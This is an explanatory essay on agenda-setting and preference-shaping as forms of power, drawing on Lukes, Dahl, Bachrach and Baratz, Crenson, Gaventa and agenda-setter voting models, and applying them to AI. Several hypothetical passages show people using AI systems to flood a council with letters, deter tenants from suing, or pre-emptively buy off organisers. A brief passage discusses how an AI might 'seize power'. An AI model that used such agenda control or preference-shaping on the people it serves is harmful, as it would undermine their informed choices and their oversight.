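# Agenda-Setting and Preference-Shaping as Forms of AI Power

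## Power, contests and control over outcomes

Agenda-setting is choosing which questions come up for decision and which answers are on offer. Preference-shaping is changing what people want. Political theorists count both as forms of power because someone who can do either may get a desired result without defeating anybody. *Power: A Radical View*, by the social theorist Steven Lukes (2021), sets out the best-known scheme that includes them alongside open victory. The book first appeared in 1974 and took up an argument among American political scientists about who ran American cities. The scheme matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people often judge AI systems by games, exams and other tests, and a record of wins is only one kind of evidence about power.

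A chess program can beat any human player without controlling anything off the board. In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer that could analyse more than 200 million moves a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, who won one of the six games, according to The New Atlantis' *The Human Checkmate*. Even the best players now have no chance against software on an ordinary laptop, as the computer scientists Barak and Edelman note in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. But people still decide whether a game takes place, what the rules are and whether anything depends on the result. Chess engines have also affected how people play, although no engine chose its moves for that purpose. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books in 2010, Kasparov remarked that people were "starting to play more like computers".

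Social media companies use feed-ranking programs to order the posts that might appear on a person's screen. Because few people scroll to the end, the order affects what a great many of them see, even though there is no opponent or score.

Lukes distinguishes controlling people from affecting them. On his account, A controls B only if A changes B in the way A wanted. Suppose a company wants its users to watch more video, changes its ranking program to achieve this, and they watch more. The company then has some control over what they watch. If the same change also makes users quarrel more, and nobody wanted that, the quarrels are a side effect.

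### Capability and control

A contest here is an open conflict in which identifiable sides compete over given options and one side wins. Chess games, elections and lawsuits are contests. Capability is how well a person or system performs an assigned task. Control over outcomes is the degree to which events depend on what an actor wants, whether or not anyone opposes that actor.

That definition of control suggests a test, which is whether the world changes when the actor's aims change and everything else is held fixed. If programmers changed a chess engine so that it played to lose, its games would end differently, but very little else would change. If they reversed the aim of a large feed-ranking program, a great many people would see different material. Whether the control in such a case belongs to the program or only to the company behind it is a separate question. In a 2025 preface printed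 in the magazine Circus Bazaar, Lukes reserves social power for human agents.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between "power to" and "power over", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces through the literature. Power to is the ability to do or obtain something. Thomas Hobbes used this sense when he defined power as a person's present means to some future apparent good, and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin points out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir*, to be able. Power over is a relation between people, classically defined by Max Weber as the probability that an actor can carry out his own will despite resistance. Some theorists treat power over as one kind of power to, the ability to impose one's will. Others, including Pitkin, think the two phrases name different concepts that shouldn't be merged.

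Control over outcomes can, but need not, involve power over other people. A farmer who digs a well and a landlord who orders a tenant to dig one both control whether they get water, but only the landlord has power over someone else. Power over people does not have to harm them. Lukes at first defined power as affecting someone contrary to that person's interests, but later called this definition a mistake because people can also be powerful by advancing the interests of others.

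The ability to win contests can differ greatly from the ability to get one's way. *Three Notions of "Power"*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives three historical cases of this difference, including Zhu Di and Kevin Systrom. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance, meaning that he was presumed to win any struggle over rank within his empire. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, but he sent them home with gifts that were often worth more, so his rank did not get him good terms of trade. Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had bargaining power. Facebook paid a billion dollars for the company in 2012, when it had 13 employees, and Systrom presumably became rich while commanding hardly anybody.

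During the smallpox wave of 1774, the English dairy farmer Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a much milder disease, because he knew that milkmaids who caught it became immune to smallpox. Edward Jenner popularised the technique as vaccination some twenty years later. Jesty wanted his family safe and got what he wanted. Louis XV of France, who had great authority and wealth, died of smallpox, also in 1774.

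Wentworth argues that some things cannot be bought or commanded. Few people in 1774 knew how to prevent smallpox, and a buyer could not have told the real method from the many fakes, so neither orders nor money would have secured it. He adds that dominance puts people in a single ranking. If Carol backs down to Bob and Bob backs down to Alice, Carol will generally back down to Alice. Bargaining power can be roughly measured as a sum of money. The ability to get what one wants has no such common scale, because the ability to immunise a family cannot be converted into the ability to reverse ageing or prove a theorem.

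Wentworth also guesses that most people who imagine an AI "seizing power" picture a display of dominance, and that a very capable system would have little use for one. Several readers disputed this in the comments. One argued that dominance underlies defence, law and taxation and will therefore stay crucial among more intelligent agents, while useful insights like Jesty's will become easy to come by. This disagreement is about which kind of power will matter most, so it doesn't undermine the distinction between them. The three anecdotes show only that the kinds of power sometimes occur separately, not how often they do.

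### Dahl's measure and the New Haven study

The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl gives a more exact definition of power over people in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. In Dahl's example, a man on a street corner commands all the drivers to keep to the right, and they do. He has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course does have power over the drivers.

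The definition yields a number. Let *w* be something A might do and *x* something B might do in response. Then

*M* = P(B does *x*, if A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, if A does not do *w*)

where P stands for probability and *M*, from the German *Macht*, for the amount of A's power. Dahl works it through with a student called Jones. Left alone, Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred. So *M* = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A polite request, on the other hand, leaves the chance at one in a hundred, and for that means *M* is zero. An amount of power is therefore always an amount for some particular means and some particular response, and Dahl doubted that anyone could combine different responses, and different numbers of people affected, into one scale.

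*M* can also be negative. If a son reliably goes swimming when his father asks him to mow the lawn, the father has a great effect on him, but the opposite of the one he wants. Dahl noted that *M* does not depend on what A intends, and in this respect it differs from control over outcomes.

Dahl's original definition also has trouble with people who comply before anyone has acted. If a shopkeeper closes early because he expects his landlord to object, the landlord has done nothing, so comparing his acting with his not acting shows no power. The political scientist David Baldwin writes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl revised his definition in 1976 so that A's preferences lead to the change in B's behaviour, partly to account for such anticipated reactions. The revised definition, like the test for control, compares what the shopkeeper does when the landlord minds with what he would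 do if the landlord did not mind.

Dahl had meanwhile found that a record of victories can badly mislead. With two colleagues, he ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy between 1946 and 1954. Nobody had kept a systematic record of what each senator did before a vote, so the researchers used the votes themselves, measuring how much more likely a bill was to pass when a given senator voted for it than when he voted against it. Dahl saw that the method would fail for a senator he called the chameleon, who takes no position beforehand, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. A chameleon who always guesses correctly is on the winning side every time and gets the top rank, even though he has no power over the Senate and is himself under its power.

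In principle, the solution is to observe what senators do before the roll call and ignore the chameleon's votes. But Dahl thought such observations would rarely be available for large numbers of decisions, in the Senate or elsewhere.

In his best-known study, *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl examined decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, to test the claim that a small elite ruled the city. He chose three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations for office. For each decision, he identified who had initiated the winning proposal, who had vetoed other people's proposals, and whose proposals had failed. He tallied these as personal successes and defeats, and considered the people with the largest share of the successes the most influential. The most influential people were mostly different in each area. Dahl concluded that power in New Haven was plural, with no single ruling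 elite.

Although Lukes criticizes the study of power through open conflict, he gives a good reason for it. Every claim that A exercised power over B includes a claim about what B would have done otherwise. That second claim usually has to be proved, but when A and B want different things and A prevails, an observer can assume that B would have acted differently without A.

The weakness is in the selection of cases. Dahl wrote that practically any dissatisfied group in New Haven could find a spokesman among the politically active, but Lukes objects that Dahl had looked only at groups that got a hearing. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had already complained in 1962 that a table of successes and defeats omits any issue that somebody keeps from coming up.

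Baldwin thinks the critics confused a method with a concept. In *Who Governs?*, Dahl counted initiatives and vetoes as one of six working measures of influence, and he also discussed political myths, belief systems and issues that never arise at some length. Lukes has since admitted that Dahl's 1957 definition of power is wide enough to cover all this. Baldwin seems right about Dahl, but the critics' objection to counting still holds for anyone who infers power from a tally of wins.

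### Three dimensions of power

Lukes sorted the dispute into three views of power, each of which takes in more than the one before. An invented town can serve to illustrate them. It has one large factory, the smoke makes people ill, and the managers would rather not pay for filters. (Lukes's own example is a real one, Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana.)

The first dimension of power is prevailing in open conflict. A councillor proposes an ordinance that would require the factory to fit filters. The managers speak against it, residents speak for it, and the council votes it down six to three. Both sides have said what they want, and anyone can see who won. Lukes (2012) observes that the winner may prevail through the rules of the game, as in a vote or a market, or through threats and offers of rewards. Dahl recorded this dimension in his table of successes and defeats.

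The second dimension of power is control over which issues and options come up for decision. In this case, the council never votes on the smoke. People in the town complain about it to their doctors and each other, but the council's chairman never finds room for the subject, or a councillor who had meant to raise it lets it drop, expecting the company to respond by moving jobs elsewhere. The company's managers may have done nothing. A researcher would find no trace of the conflict in the council's minutes but would find it by going door to door, because the residents know they have a grievance.

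The third dimension of power is shaping what others believe and want so that they do not object. In this version of the town, residents have no complaints even when a researcher comes to their door. They grew up with the haze, and their schools and local paper, which depend on the company, have always treated it as a sign of prosperity. They see it as natural, unchangeable or even good. Lukes holds that power may have produced this agreement. To show that it did, an investigator needs grounds for thinking that the residents would otherwise have wanted clean air, and must identify the mechanism that kept them from wanting it. Both the grounds and the mechanism are hard to establish. Lukes appeals to the residents' "real interests". Baldwin, one of the critics of this notion, points out that people may knowingly put up with smoke for the sake of jobs.

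In all three versions the factory keeps emitting smoke, as the managers want. Suppose that in each version the town would have got filters if the managers had wanted them. The managers then have the same control over the outcome in all three, but an observer who counted victories would credit them with one in the first version and none in the other two.

These comparisons go wrong when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. If the factory's managers and its trade union, which fears layoffs, would each have blocked the ordinance alone, then removing either one's opposition changes nothing, even though together they settled the matter. Lukes calls this an "operative" exercise of power, as distinct from an "effective" one, in which A makes the difference, and he leaves open how a researcher should identify it. A low score on Dahl's measure is therefore weak evidence of powerlessness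 when several strong actors want the same thing.

Many writers call the three dimensions of power its three "faces", a word that comes from the title of Bachrach and Baratz's article "Two Faces of Power".

In the preface in Circus Bazaar, Lukes calls the dimensions "mutually inseparable" and takes censorship as his example. People silenced by the state begin to censor themselves, and may in time come to believe in the limits it set. The influence can also run the other way, when shared symbols and rituals sustain a resistance that becomes open conflict once the moment looks right. In the factory town, one crushing defeat over the ordinance might keep the subject off the council's agenda for twenty years, and children who grew up in those years might never think of smoke as something a council could deal with. A victory can therefore affect far more than the decision it settles, though it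 can also affect nothing else, as in chess.

This makes it harder to infer what an AI system controls from what it can do, even if it surpasses people at every task. Some tasks, such as persuading people or drafting the proposals a committee will consider, are close to the second and third dimensions of power, and a system that excelled at them might gain control that way. But somebody still has to give it the task and act on the result, and Barak and Edelman remark that firms and societies do not generally give authority to whoever has the strongest intellect. A system could also control outcomes without winning any contest, if nobody thought to oppose it.

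## Deciding which contests take place

Around 1960, sociologists studying who ran American cities usually found a small elite, while political scientists such as Dahl found that many groups shared power. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, thought this pattern was too regular to be a coincidence and argued that each group's assumptions had determined its results. The political scientists had studied how people make decisions but overlooked how people keep a question from coming up.

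*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) named this second activity nondecision-making. It occurs when prevailing values, accepted rules, existing power relations or the instruments of force keep a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. For example, they may keep a clean-air ordinance from ever reaching a council, which leaves no vote to record. A council vote to postpone the ordinance would be a decision, and the minutes would record who voted which way.

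Bachrach and Baratz built on a phrase from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that organization is "the mobilization of bias". Lukes (2021), in *Power*, quotes the sentence that follows: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." Any institution has procedures and habits that make some conflicts easy to pursue and others hard. A court, for example, can hear a tenant's claim against a landlord, but it has no procedure for a complaint that the whole town is badly laid out. Bachrach and Baratz thought the bias usually favours a minority, but they allowed that it can also favour a clear majority, as opponents of the Vietnam War had found.

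### Ways of keeping an issue out

The simplest method is to refuse an issue a hearing. Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of the Rules Committee in the United States House of Representatives, which can keep a bill from reaching the floor. A refusal can also look like a concession, as when officials set up a task force that can listen to people for months but has no authority to give them anything. Bachrach and Baratz found that Baltimore's mayor and business leaders deflected black residents' demands by making certain appointments and setting up task forces on poverty.

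A city that uses an AI system to sort its mail gives the system some influence over which issues the council considers. Suppose residents of the factory town write to the health department about coughs, to the sanitation department about soot and to the tax assessor about house prices. Even if the system files every letter correctly, the council may never learn that the town has a smoke problem, because the categories separate complaints that share a cause. If somebody chose those categories to spare the factory, that person has used the system to control the agenda. If the categories simply follow the city's departments, the bias existed before the city adopted the system.

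Rules can keep an issue off the agenda without anyone rejecting it. Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman studied a small town they called Springdale, where by tradition every town decision had to be unanimous. A single objector could stop a proposal, so there was little point in raising anything controversial. The order of votes can also decide the result, and voting theorists have worked out exactly how. An AI system that drafts complaint forms also makes rules that can exclude issues, since a form with no place to mention smoke will collect no complaints about it.

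In a 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz added that people can also defeat a demand after it has been approved, while officials are carrying out the decision. This falls outside the narrower meaning of nondecision, but it matters for AI systems that do administrative work. For example, the council might pass its ordinance, but the program that schedules inspections might never send anyone to the factory.

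People also stay silent because they expect to lose. Springdale's school administrators had serious grievances, but they knew that the town's leaders held rural values and that few were professionals, so they decided to keep their complaints to themselves. Nobody else made a decision about those complaints. The political theorist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Bachrach and Baratz noted that people can misjudge those reactions, giving way to a wish the other person does not have or fearing a penalty the other never meant to impose.

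Anticipated reactions do not prove that an elite is in charge, because elites also hold back when they fear how others will react. *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (Wolfinger, 1971) cites a study of Seattle in which most of the businessmen the researcher identified as the city's leading influentials favoured a law against compulsory union membership but were afraid to say so in public. The measure failed. Wolfinger also points out that Springdale's village board sometimes gave way to a residents' club because the board feared a rival slate of candidates.

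The school administrators had made a calculation that they could revise the next year, but after enough defeats people may stop considering whether to try. Lukes writes that the weight of Baltimore's institutions long kept black residents from even trying to enter city politics. This resignation borders on the third dimension of power, because people still know what they want but no longer think of it as something to ask for.

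In his 2025 preface in Circus Bazaar, Lukes describes how an actor can put so many issues on the agenda that nobody can attend to any of them for long, the reverse of keeping issues off it. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, recommended this as "flooding the zone". Within days of returning to office in January 2025, Trump had fired inspectors general, granted clemency to January 6 defendants, frozen federal hiring and moved to end birthright citizenship. He then ordered a freeze on trillions of dollars in grants and loans. Lukes calls the method "demobilization through chaos" and says it works by continually distracting people, whatever the issues are.

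He describes this tactic but does not measure its effect. Flooding should work best on people who choose what to attend to, such as editors and voters, and less well on a court that must rule on every case before it. With AI, the tactic takes little effort. A company that wanted to bury complaints about smoke could have an AI system write the council ten thousand different letters about parking and drains, each needing a reply.

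### Gary and East Chicago

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He first showed, as Lukes reports, that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully account for the differences among cities. He then compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago took action in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

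East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary had a strong party organization and one dominant employer, U.S. Steel. Crenson concluded that U.S. Steel had held back the issue of air pollution in Gary for years mainly through its reputation, since local politicians expected it to object and did not want to provoke it. Campaigners could not get the company to take a position. Its executives agreed that the air was terrible but went no further, and one campaigner told Crenson that an open fight might have achieved something.

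A comparison of two cities that differ in at least two relevant ways cannot show which difference mattered. Crenson therefore also used interviews with leaders in 51 cities, and found that the issue tended to make less progress where industry had a reputation for power. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that this reduced the cities to "statistical artifacts" and revealed little about power in any actual community. That criticism is fair for the survey but not for the work on Gary, where Crenson followed the issue over many years. A more serious worry is that he learned about industry's reputation from local informants, who may have credited industry with power partly because nothing had been done about the smoke. Still, Gary lagged a very similar neighbour by thirteen years, a long delay that the company's known public actions do little to explain.

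### An Appalachian valley

In *Power and Powerlessness*, Gaventa (1982) studied the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. The valley was rich in coal, but many of its people were out of work, malnourished or ill with black lung. According to *Extending Gaventa*, a later conference paper about the book, a British-owned company called the American Association held most of the land and coal. Gaventa wanted to know why such inequality produced so little rebellion.

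Gaventa traced how industry had come to control the valley and how a wave of union protest rose and collapsed between 1929 and 1933. He then studied the valley of his own time, examining local elections, the issues that did and did not come up in them, and a reform movement inside the United Mine Workers. Opposition could be dangerous. Jock Yablonski, who had challenged the union's leadership, was murdered in 1969.

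Gaventa (2020), in *Beyond the Prepositions*, summarizes his findings in Lukes's terms. Over time, elites shaped decisions about resources to their advantage, gradually used their position to keep key issues off the agenda, and instilled a sense of powerlessness. The valley's history makes this account persuasive, because people there had fought when they thought they had a chance, and had lost. A visitor unaware of that history might have mistaken the valley's quiet for contentment.

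The anthropologist James Scott objected in 1990 that Gaventa had underestimated resistance, some of which people may have hidden from both researchers and the company. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, calls this one of the most useful criticisms of the book. He also describes two local groups that grew out of activists' research into who owned the land. They fought destructive mining and unequal taxation, and became statewide organizations. Resignation in the valley was thus neither complete nor permanent, and learning who owned the land helped to end some of it.

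The valley's last mines closed in 2020. *Power and Just Transitions* (Gaventa and Schwartzman, 2026) follows the struggles over power there through coal's decline. Return visits like this are a good way to study resignation, because a dominant company's presence may have kept people from raising the issues that surface after it has gone.

### Whether anyone can observe a nondecision

Wolfinger, who had worked on the New Haven research, thought the idea useless for fieldwork. He argued that it rested on unrealistic assumptions and required data that researchers often could not get, and that even the data they could get would not support sensible conclusions about power.

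In New Haven, Mayor Richard Lee set up a Citizens Action Commission that included leading businessmen, and it raised no objection to his plans for urban renewal. Dahl took this as part of the evidence that business did not control the programme. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would want to oppose. Wolfinger, who had watched Lee at work, replied that the mayor had won the commission over, and that by the early 1960s people in New Haven thought he controlled it. The commission's silence fits both accounts equally well, so to choose between them one has to know what Lee wanted to propose and what he was afraid of.

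Counting nondecisions is even harder. In 1970 Bachrach and Baratz redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger pointed out that this seems to include every ordinary victory. He found that in Baltimore they had counted conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on task forces and even a business association's support for racial integration. The political scientist Nelson Polsby added that for every event, infinitely many things do not happen, and asked who is to say which of them matter. Silence is also not always a sign of power. Wolfinger cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a person may sensibly stay out of a campaign because one more participant will hardly affect the result.

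Debnam thought that Bachrach and Baratz had conflated covert control, in which someone intends to suppress an issue, with a general mobilization of bias, which no one has to intend and which can work even against those in charge. He believed that researchers could study covert control with the ordinary methods of decision-making analysis, so the new concept added nothing.

Bachrach and Baratz had answered part of this in advance. In 1963 they granted that a nondecision is invisible, but maintained that an observer can find the latent issue and the bias working against it, and can study how the bias affects the issue. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, their 1975 reply to Debnam, they accused him of contradicting himself, since he held that existing methods could detect such acts but also called them unobservable nonevents. They conceded that their own idea of interests, which relied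 on what people knowingly want, might be too narrow where nobody dissents even in private. Lukes adds, correctly, that the difficulty of proving an exercise of power does not show that there was none, though it also gives no reason to assume that power was exercised.

The critics were right that nobody can meaningfully count all nondecisions, but they were too pessimistic about observing particular ones. Some kinds leave much better evidence than others. A refused hearing may leave a petition or a bill that died in committee. Rules are often written down, but a researcher still has to find the people they kept out. When people keep quiet because they expect to lose, interviews can bring out the grievance. A comparison like Crenson's can also help address Olson's point, because Gary's residents had no more reason than East Chicago's to leave the work to others. Resignation leaves little trace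 in the present, so the evidence has to come from earlier protests or from a revival once the dominant party weakens. Flooding is easy to see, but it is hard to show that people would have acted on a particular issue if fewer issues had been competing for their attention.

### When nobody contests the winner

Hardly anyone was willing to start a public fight with U.S. Steel over smoke, so the company did not need to win one. An AI system that reliably wins contests could likewise deter people from challenging its owner.

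Imagine a large landlord who keeps tenants' deposits without good reason. A tenant who sues can recover $5,000, and suing costs $1,000 in fees and lost time, whatever the result. If money is all that matters to the tenant, suing is worthwhile only when

*p* × 5,000 > 1,000

where *p* is the tenant's estimate of the chance of winning. The tenant therefore needs to believe that this chance is above 20 per cent. While human lawyers represent the landlord, tenants win 40 per cent of their cases, and many sue. The landlord then hires an AI system to prepare his cases, and tenants start to win only 5 per cent. An average lawsuit now brings in $250 and costs $1,000. Once tenants realize this, they stop suing.

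From then on, no cases go to court, and the landlord keeps every deposit he wants to keep. He used to lose two in five of those that tenants contested. Someone who measured his power by counting victories, as Dahl did in New Haven, would conclude that he had none left, because he no longer wins any cases. His earlier victories in court have given him second-dimension power, which he can keep using at almost no cost.

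Winning contests gives the winner control over the agenda only when the contests, unlike chess games, are about something that matters outside them, and when losing, or even taking part, leaves a participant much worse off.

Even then the effect is not automatic. Bachrach and Baratz observed that using force in one case makes threats more credible in others, which is the mechanism here. But they also noted that resistance stiffened when the Nazis killed hostages in occupied countries. Fear of injury did not stop the black protesters who sat in at segregated Southern businesses, because they cared more about their cause than their safety. Some of the landlord's tenants might likewise sue on principle, or take the matter to a legislature, where his system's skill in court would matter less.

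The tenants' silence depends on what they believe about their chances, and once they stop suing they learn nothing new about those chances. If a change in the law made their cases much stronger, they might not notice for years. Meanwhile, the lawyers who used to take such cases would move on to other work, and new tenants might come to expect not to get their deposits back. Their silence would then have changed from a calculation into something more like the resignation Gaventa found.

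### Prediction as a fourth face of power

*The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) argues that AI has added a fourth face to the three faces of power that Lukes described. This "pre-emptive power" works by anticipating what is likely to happen and shaping the outcome in advance. In this account, an AI system forecasts events, ranks the possible futures by importance and recommends what to do about them. It then puts resources, rules and defaults in place and sets off prepared actions when certain conditions hold. A forecast has little power if it only appears in a report, but once it determines the order of an investigator's queue, it affects who is investigated before the investigator has made any choice.

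Most of the examples fit the older scheme. Whoever controls an investigator's queue controls which cases come up, which is the second dimension of power. Showing a person more of some stories and less of others may shape their beliefs, which is the third. A trading program that reacts within milliseconds simply beats slower traders.

One kind of case fits less easily. Under the rule of anticipated reactions, the weaker party foresees trouble and keeps quiet, but a predictive system lets the stronger party foresee trouble and act first. Suppose the landlord's system identifies the few tenants who are likely to start a tenants' association, and he offers each of them a cheap flat in another building, so no association forms. He has not defeated anyone, refused anyone a hearing or changed anyone's mind about rent. An interviewer might find no suppressed demand, because nobody got as far as making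 one.

But people did this long before computers. Employers and politicians have often bought off likely troublemakers, and Lukes had already written that the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising. Lukes distinguishes his three dimensions of power by what the powerful control, and prediction, like money, can be used in all three. Tumin and Edelmann therefore seem to have identified a stronger means of exercising power rather than a fourth dimension. They give examples but no measurements, so it is unclear how much stronger it is.

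Machine prediction may even make some nondecisions easier to prove, because a system has to forecast a grievance before it can head it off. If the landlord keeps the forecasts and a court can obtain them, they will show which demands he expected and what he did to prevent them. Crenson had to piece together that kind of evidence from interviews years later.

### Who chooses the problems

Mathematicians are now in open dispute with AI companies over which problems deserve effort and why. In September 2026, Terence Tao and colleagues published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement in which 25 Fields Medal winners declared that the companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark is harming mathematics. Better AI performance would not settle the dispute, because the medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems and object that solving them is only a proxy for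 the real goal, which is understanding.

Any power the companies have over the agenda comes from the money and attention that follow their choices, since they have not forbidden anyone to work on anything. Famous problems make good benchmarks because outsiders have heard of them and it is usually clear when someone has solved one. A clearer explanation of an accepted theorem is much harder to score. A research programme built around benchmarks will therefore tend to favour solutions over explanations, even if nobody in the company opposes work on explanations. This is a mobilization of bias in Schattschneider's sense.

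The medallists also have a stake in the agenda. Eminent mathematicians have long influenced which problems their colleagues consider important, and a company that can pick a famous problem and have machines solve it depends less on their judgment. The medallists are some of the most respected people in the field and have complained publicly, whereas Springdale's school administrators stayed silent. A student who quietly gives up a line of research because a machine will probably finish it first is much more like the administrators, and would not appear in any record of the dispute.

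## How an agenda setter without a vote can get its way

Keeping an issue off the agenda protects the status quo. People who want something new have to put a proposal to a vote, so they seem to need the voters' consent. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have worked out how much the need for consent restrains an agenda setter, meaning whoever chooses which proposals a group votes on and in what order. In some cases it hardly restrains the setter. This depends largely on the default, which is what happens if the group adopts no proposal.

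### A single take-it-or-leave-it vote

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials such as school superintendents, who want the largest budget they can get but need residents to approve it in a referendum. In their model, only the official can make a proposal, the official knows what the voters want, and the referendum is held only once. If voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a default already set by law.

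Suppose the voters are ordered by how much each would most like to spend. The median voter, who is in the middle, wants to spend 50, and the default is 20. Suppose also that each voter prefers whichever amount is closer to his or her ideal, and votes yes when indifferent. Both 20 and 80 are 30 away from the median voter's ideal, so the median voter will accept 80. So will everyone who wants to spend more than 50, because their ideals are closer to 80 than to 20. Together they are a majority. A proposal of 81 would fail, because the median voter and everyone who wants to spend less would prefer the default. The official therefore proposes 80 and gets it.

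For a median ideal *m* and a lower default *d*, the most the official can get is

2*m* − *d*

With a default of 10 this comes to 90, and with a default of zero it comes to 100. Lowering the default by a dollar raises the budget that voters approve by a dollar. If the default is 50 or more, no increase can pass, so the official can only leave the default in place.

If anyone could make proposals, somebody could propose 70, which a majority prefers to 80. Somebody else could then propose 60, and the proposals would stop at 50, which beats every other amount. The official gets the extra 30 because nobody else can make proposals.

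Romer and Rosenthal prove that when the default is below the median ideal, lowering it further never reduces the budget that passes, even if voters care about more than distance from their ideal budgets. In this more general case, however, the decisive voter may not be the median one. In their example, a highway department asks three voters to pay for a bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters approve, and the decisive voter changes several times as the old bridge's condition changes. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a plan so costly that all three would have preferred a cheaper one.

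Attempts to control spending can therefore backfire. When the paper appeared, the US Congress was considering bills that would have made agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that, for programmes nobody wanted to lose, a zero default could help an agency get more money. Voters may likewise be better off if officials can collect some tax without asking them, because a refusal then does less damage. Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test in Oregon, where each school district could levy an amount based on its 1916 spending without a vote. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts that had spent little in 1916 would later have larger budgets.

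Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (1990) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The model assumes that one official has a monopoly on proposals and knows the voters' preferences. It also assumes that voters know what they are voting on, but relaxing that assumption can make the setter stronger. Lupia (1992) identifies conditions under which any uncertainty among voters, combined with a monopoly on proposals, leaves them with a choice between the default and the setter's favourite policy, neither of which has to be close to what any voter wants.

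### Four policies and three votes

In a single vote, the setter can only get a policy that a majority prefers to the default. With several votes in a row, the setter can sometimes get a policy that every voter likes less than the default. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows this with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The setter, who cannot vote, and three voters rank the policies as follows:

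| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

The initial default is *z*, the setter's least favourite policy. In each of three rounds, the setter proposes a policy and the voters choose by majority between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the third round takes effect.

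The setter proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*. If the voters treat each vote as if it were the last, *y* passes because voters 2 and 3 prefer it to *z*. Then *x* replaces *y* because voters 1 and 2 prefer it, and *w* replaces *x* because voters 1 and 3 prefer it. The group ends up with *w*, even though all three voters prefer *z*, where they started.

This is possible because the majority's preferences form a cycle: *w* beats *x*, *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *w*. Each voter ranks the options consistently, and the cycle appears only when the votes are added up.

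Even voters who see the trap do not avoid it. Backward induction, which means working out the last round first and then each earlier round in turn, shows why. In the last round, the setter will propose the policy it likes best among those that a majority prefers to the default. If the default is still *z*, it will propose *y*, the only policy that beats *z*. If the default is *y*, it will propose *x*, and if the default is *x*, it will propose *w*.

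Now suppose two rounds remain and the default is *z*. The setter proposes *y*. The voters know that if they accept it, the final round will turn *y* into *x*, and if they reject it, the final round will turn *z* into *y*. So they are choosing between *x* and *y*, and voters 1 and 2 accept *y* because they prefer *x*. The same reasoning gives the final result for every default and every number of rounds.

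| Current default | Result with one round left | With two left | With three left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | *y* | *x* | *w* |
| *y* | *x* | *w* | *w* |
| *x* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |

At the start, then, the voters know that accepting *y* leads to *w* and that rejecting it leads to *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote yes. They face the same choice between *w* and *x* in the second and third rounds, and they cast every yes vote. In the first round, voter 1 helps replace *z*, her favourite, with *y*, the policy she likes least. In the second, voter 2 votes against his favourite, *x*, because he knows that accepting it now will lead to *w*.

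The three voters would do better if they could all promise to reject every proposal. But voters 2 and 3 would break that promise in the last round, when the setter offered them *y*. Knowing this, voters 1 and 2 would break it a round earlier to get *x* instead of *y*, and voters 1 and 3 would break it at the start to get *w* instead of *x*. Each additional round lets the setter win over a different pair.

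### The theorem and its predecessors

Ali and colleagues call the setter's and voters' preferences manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. In the example, *y* is such an improvement on *z*, *x* on *y*, and *w* on *x*. They prove that, when there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, a setter with enough rounds gets her favourite policy from every possible default if and only if the preferences are manipulable. When they are, one round fewer than the number of policies is always enough.

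The setter in this theorem cannot commit to future proposals. In each round, she chooses the proposal that is best for her at that point, and the voters know she will. Earlier work had mostly studied setters who announced a complete list of proposals in advance.

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) considers policies with several dimensions, such as a school budget, a police budget and a tax rate. When voters are short-sighted, majority circles usually include almost every possible policy, so a setter can get from nearly any starting point to nearly any destination by choosing the right sequence of votes. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends this result to a much wider range of preferences. The destinations include policies that are worse for everyone than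 some alternative, as *w* is worse than *z* for all three voters above.

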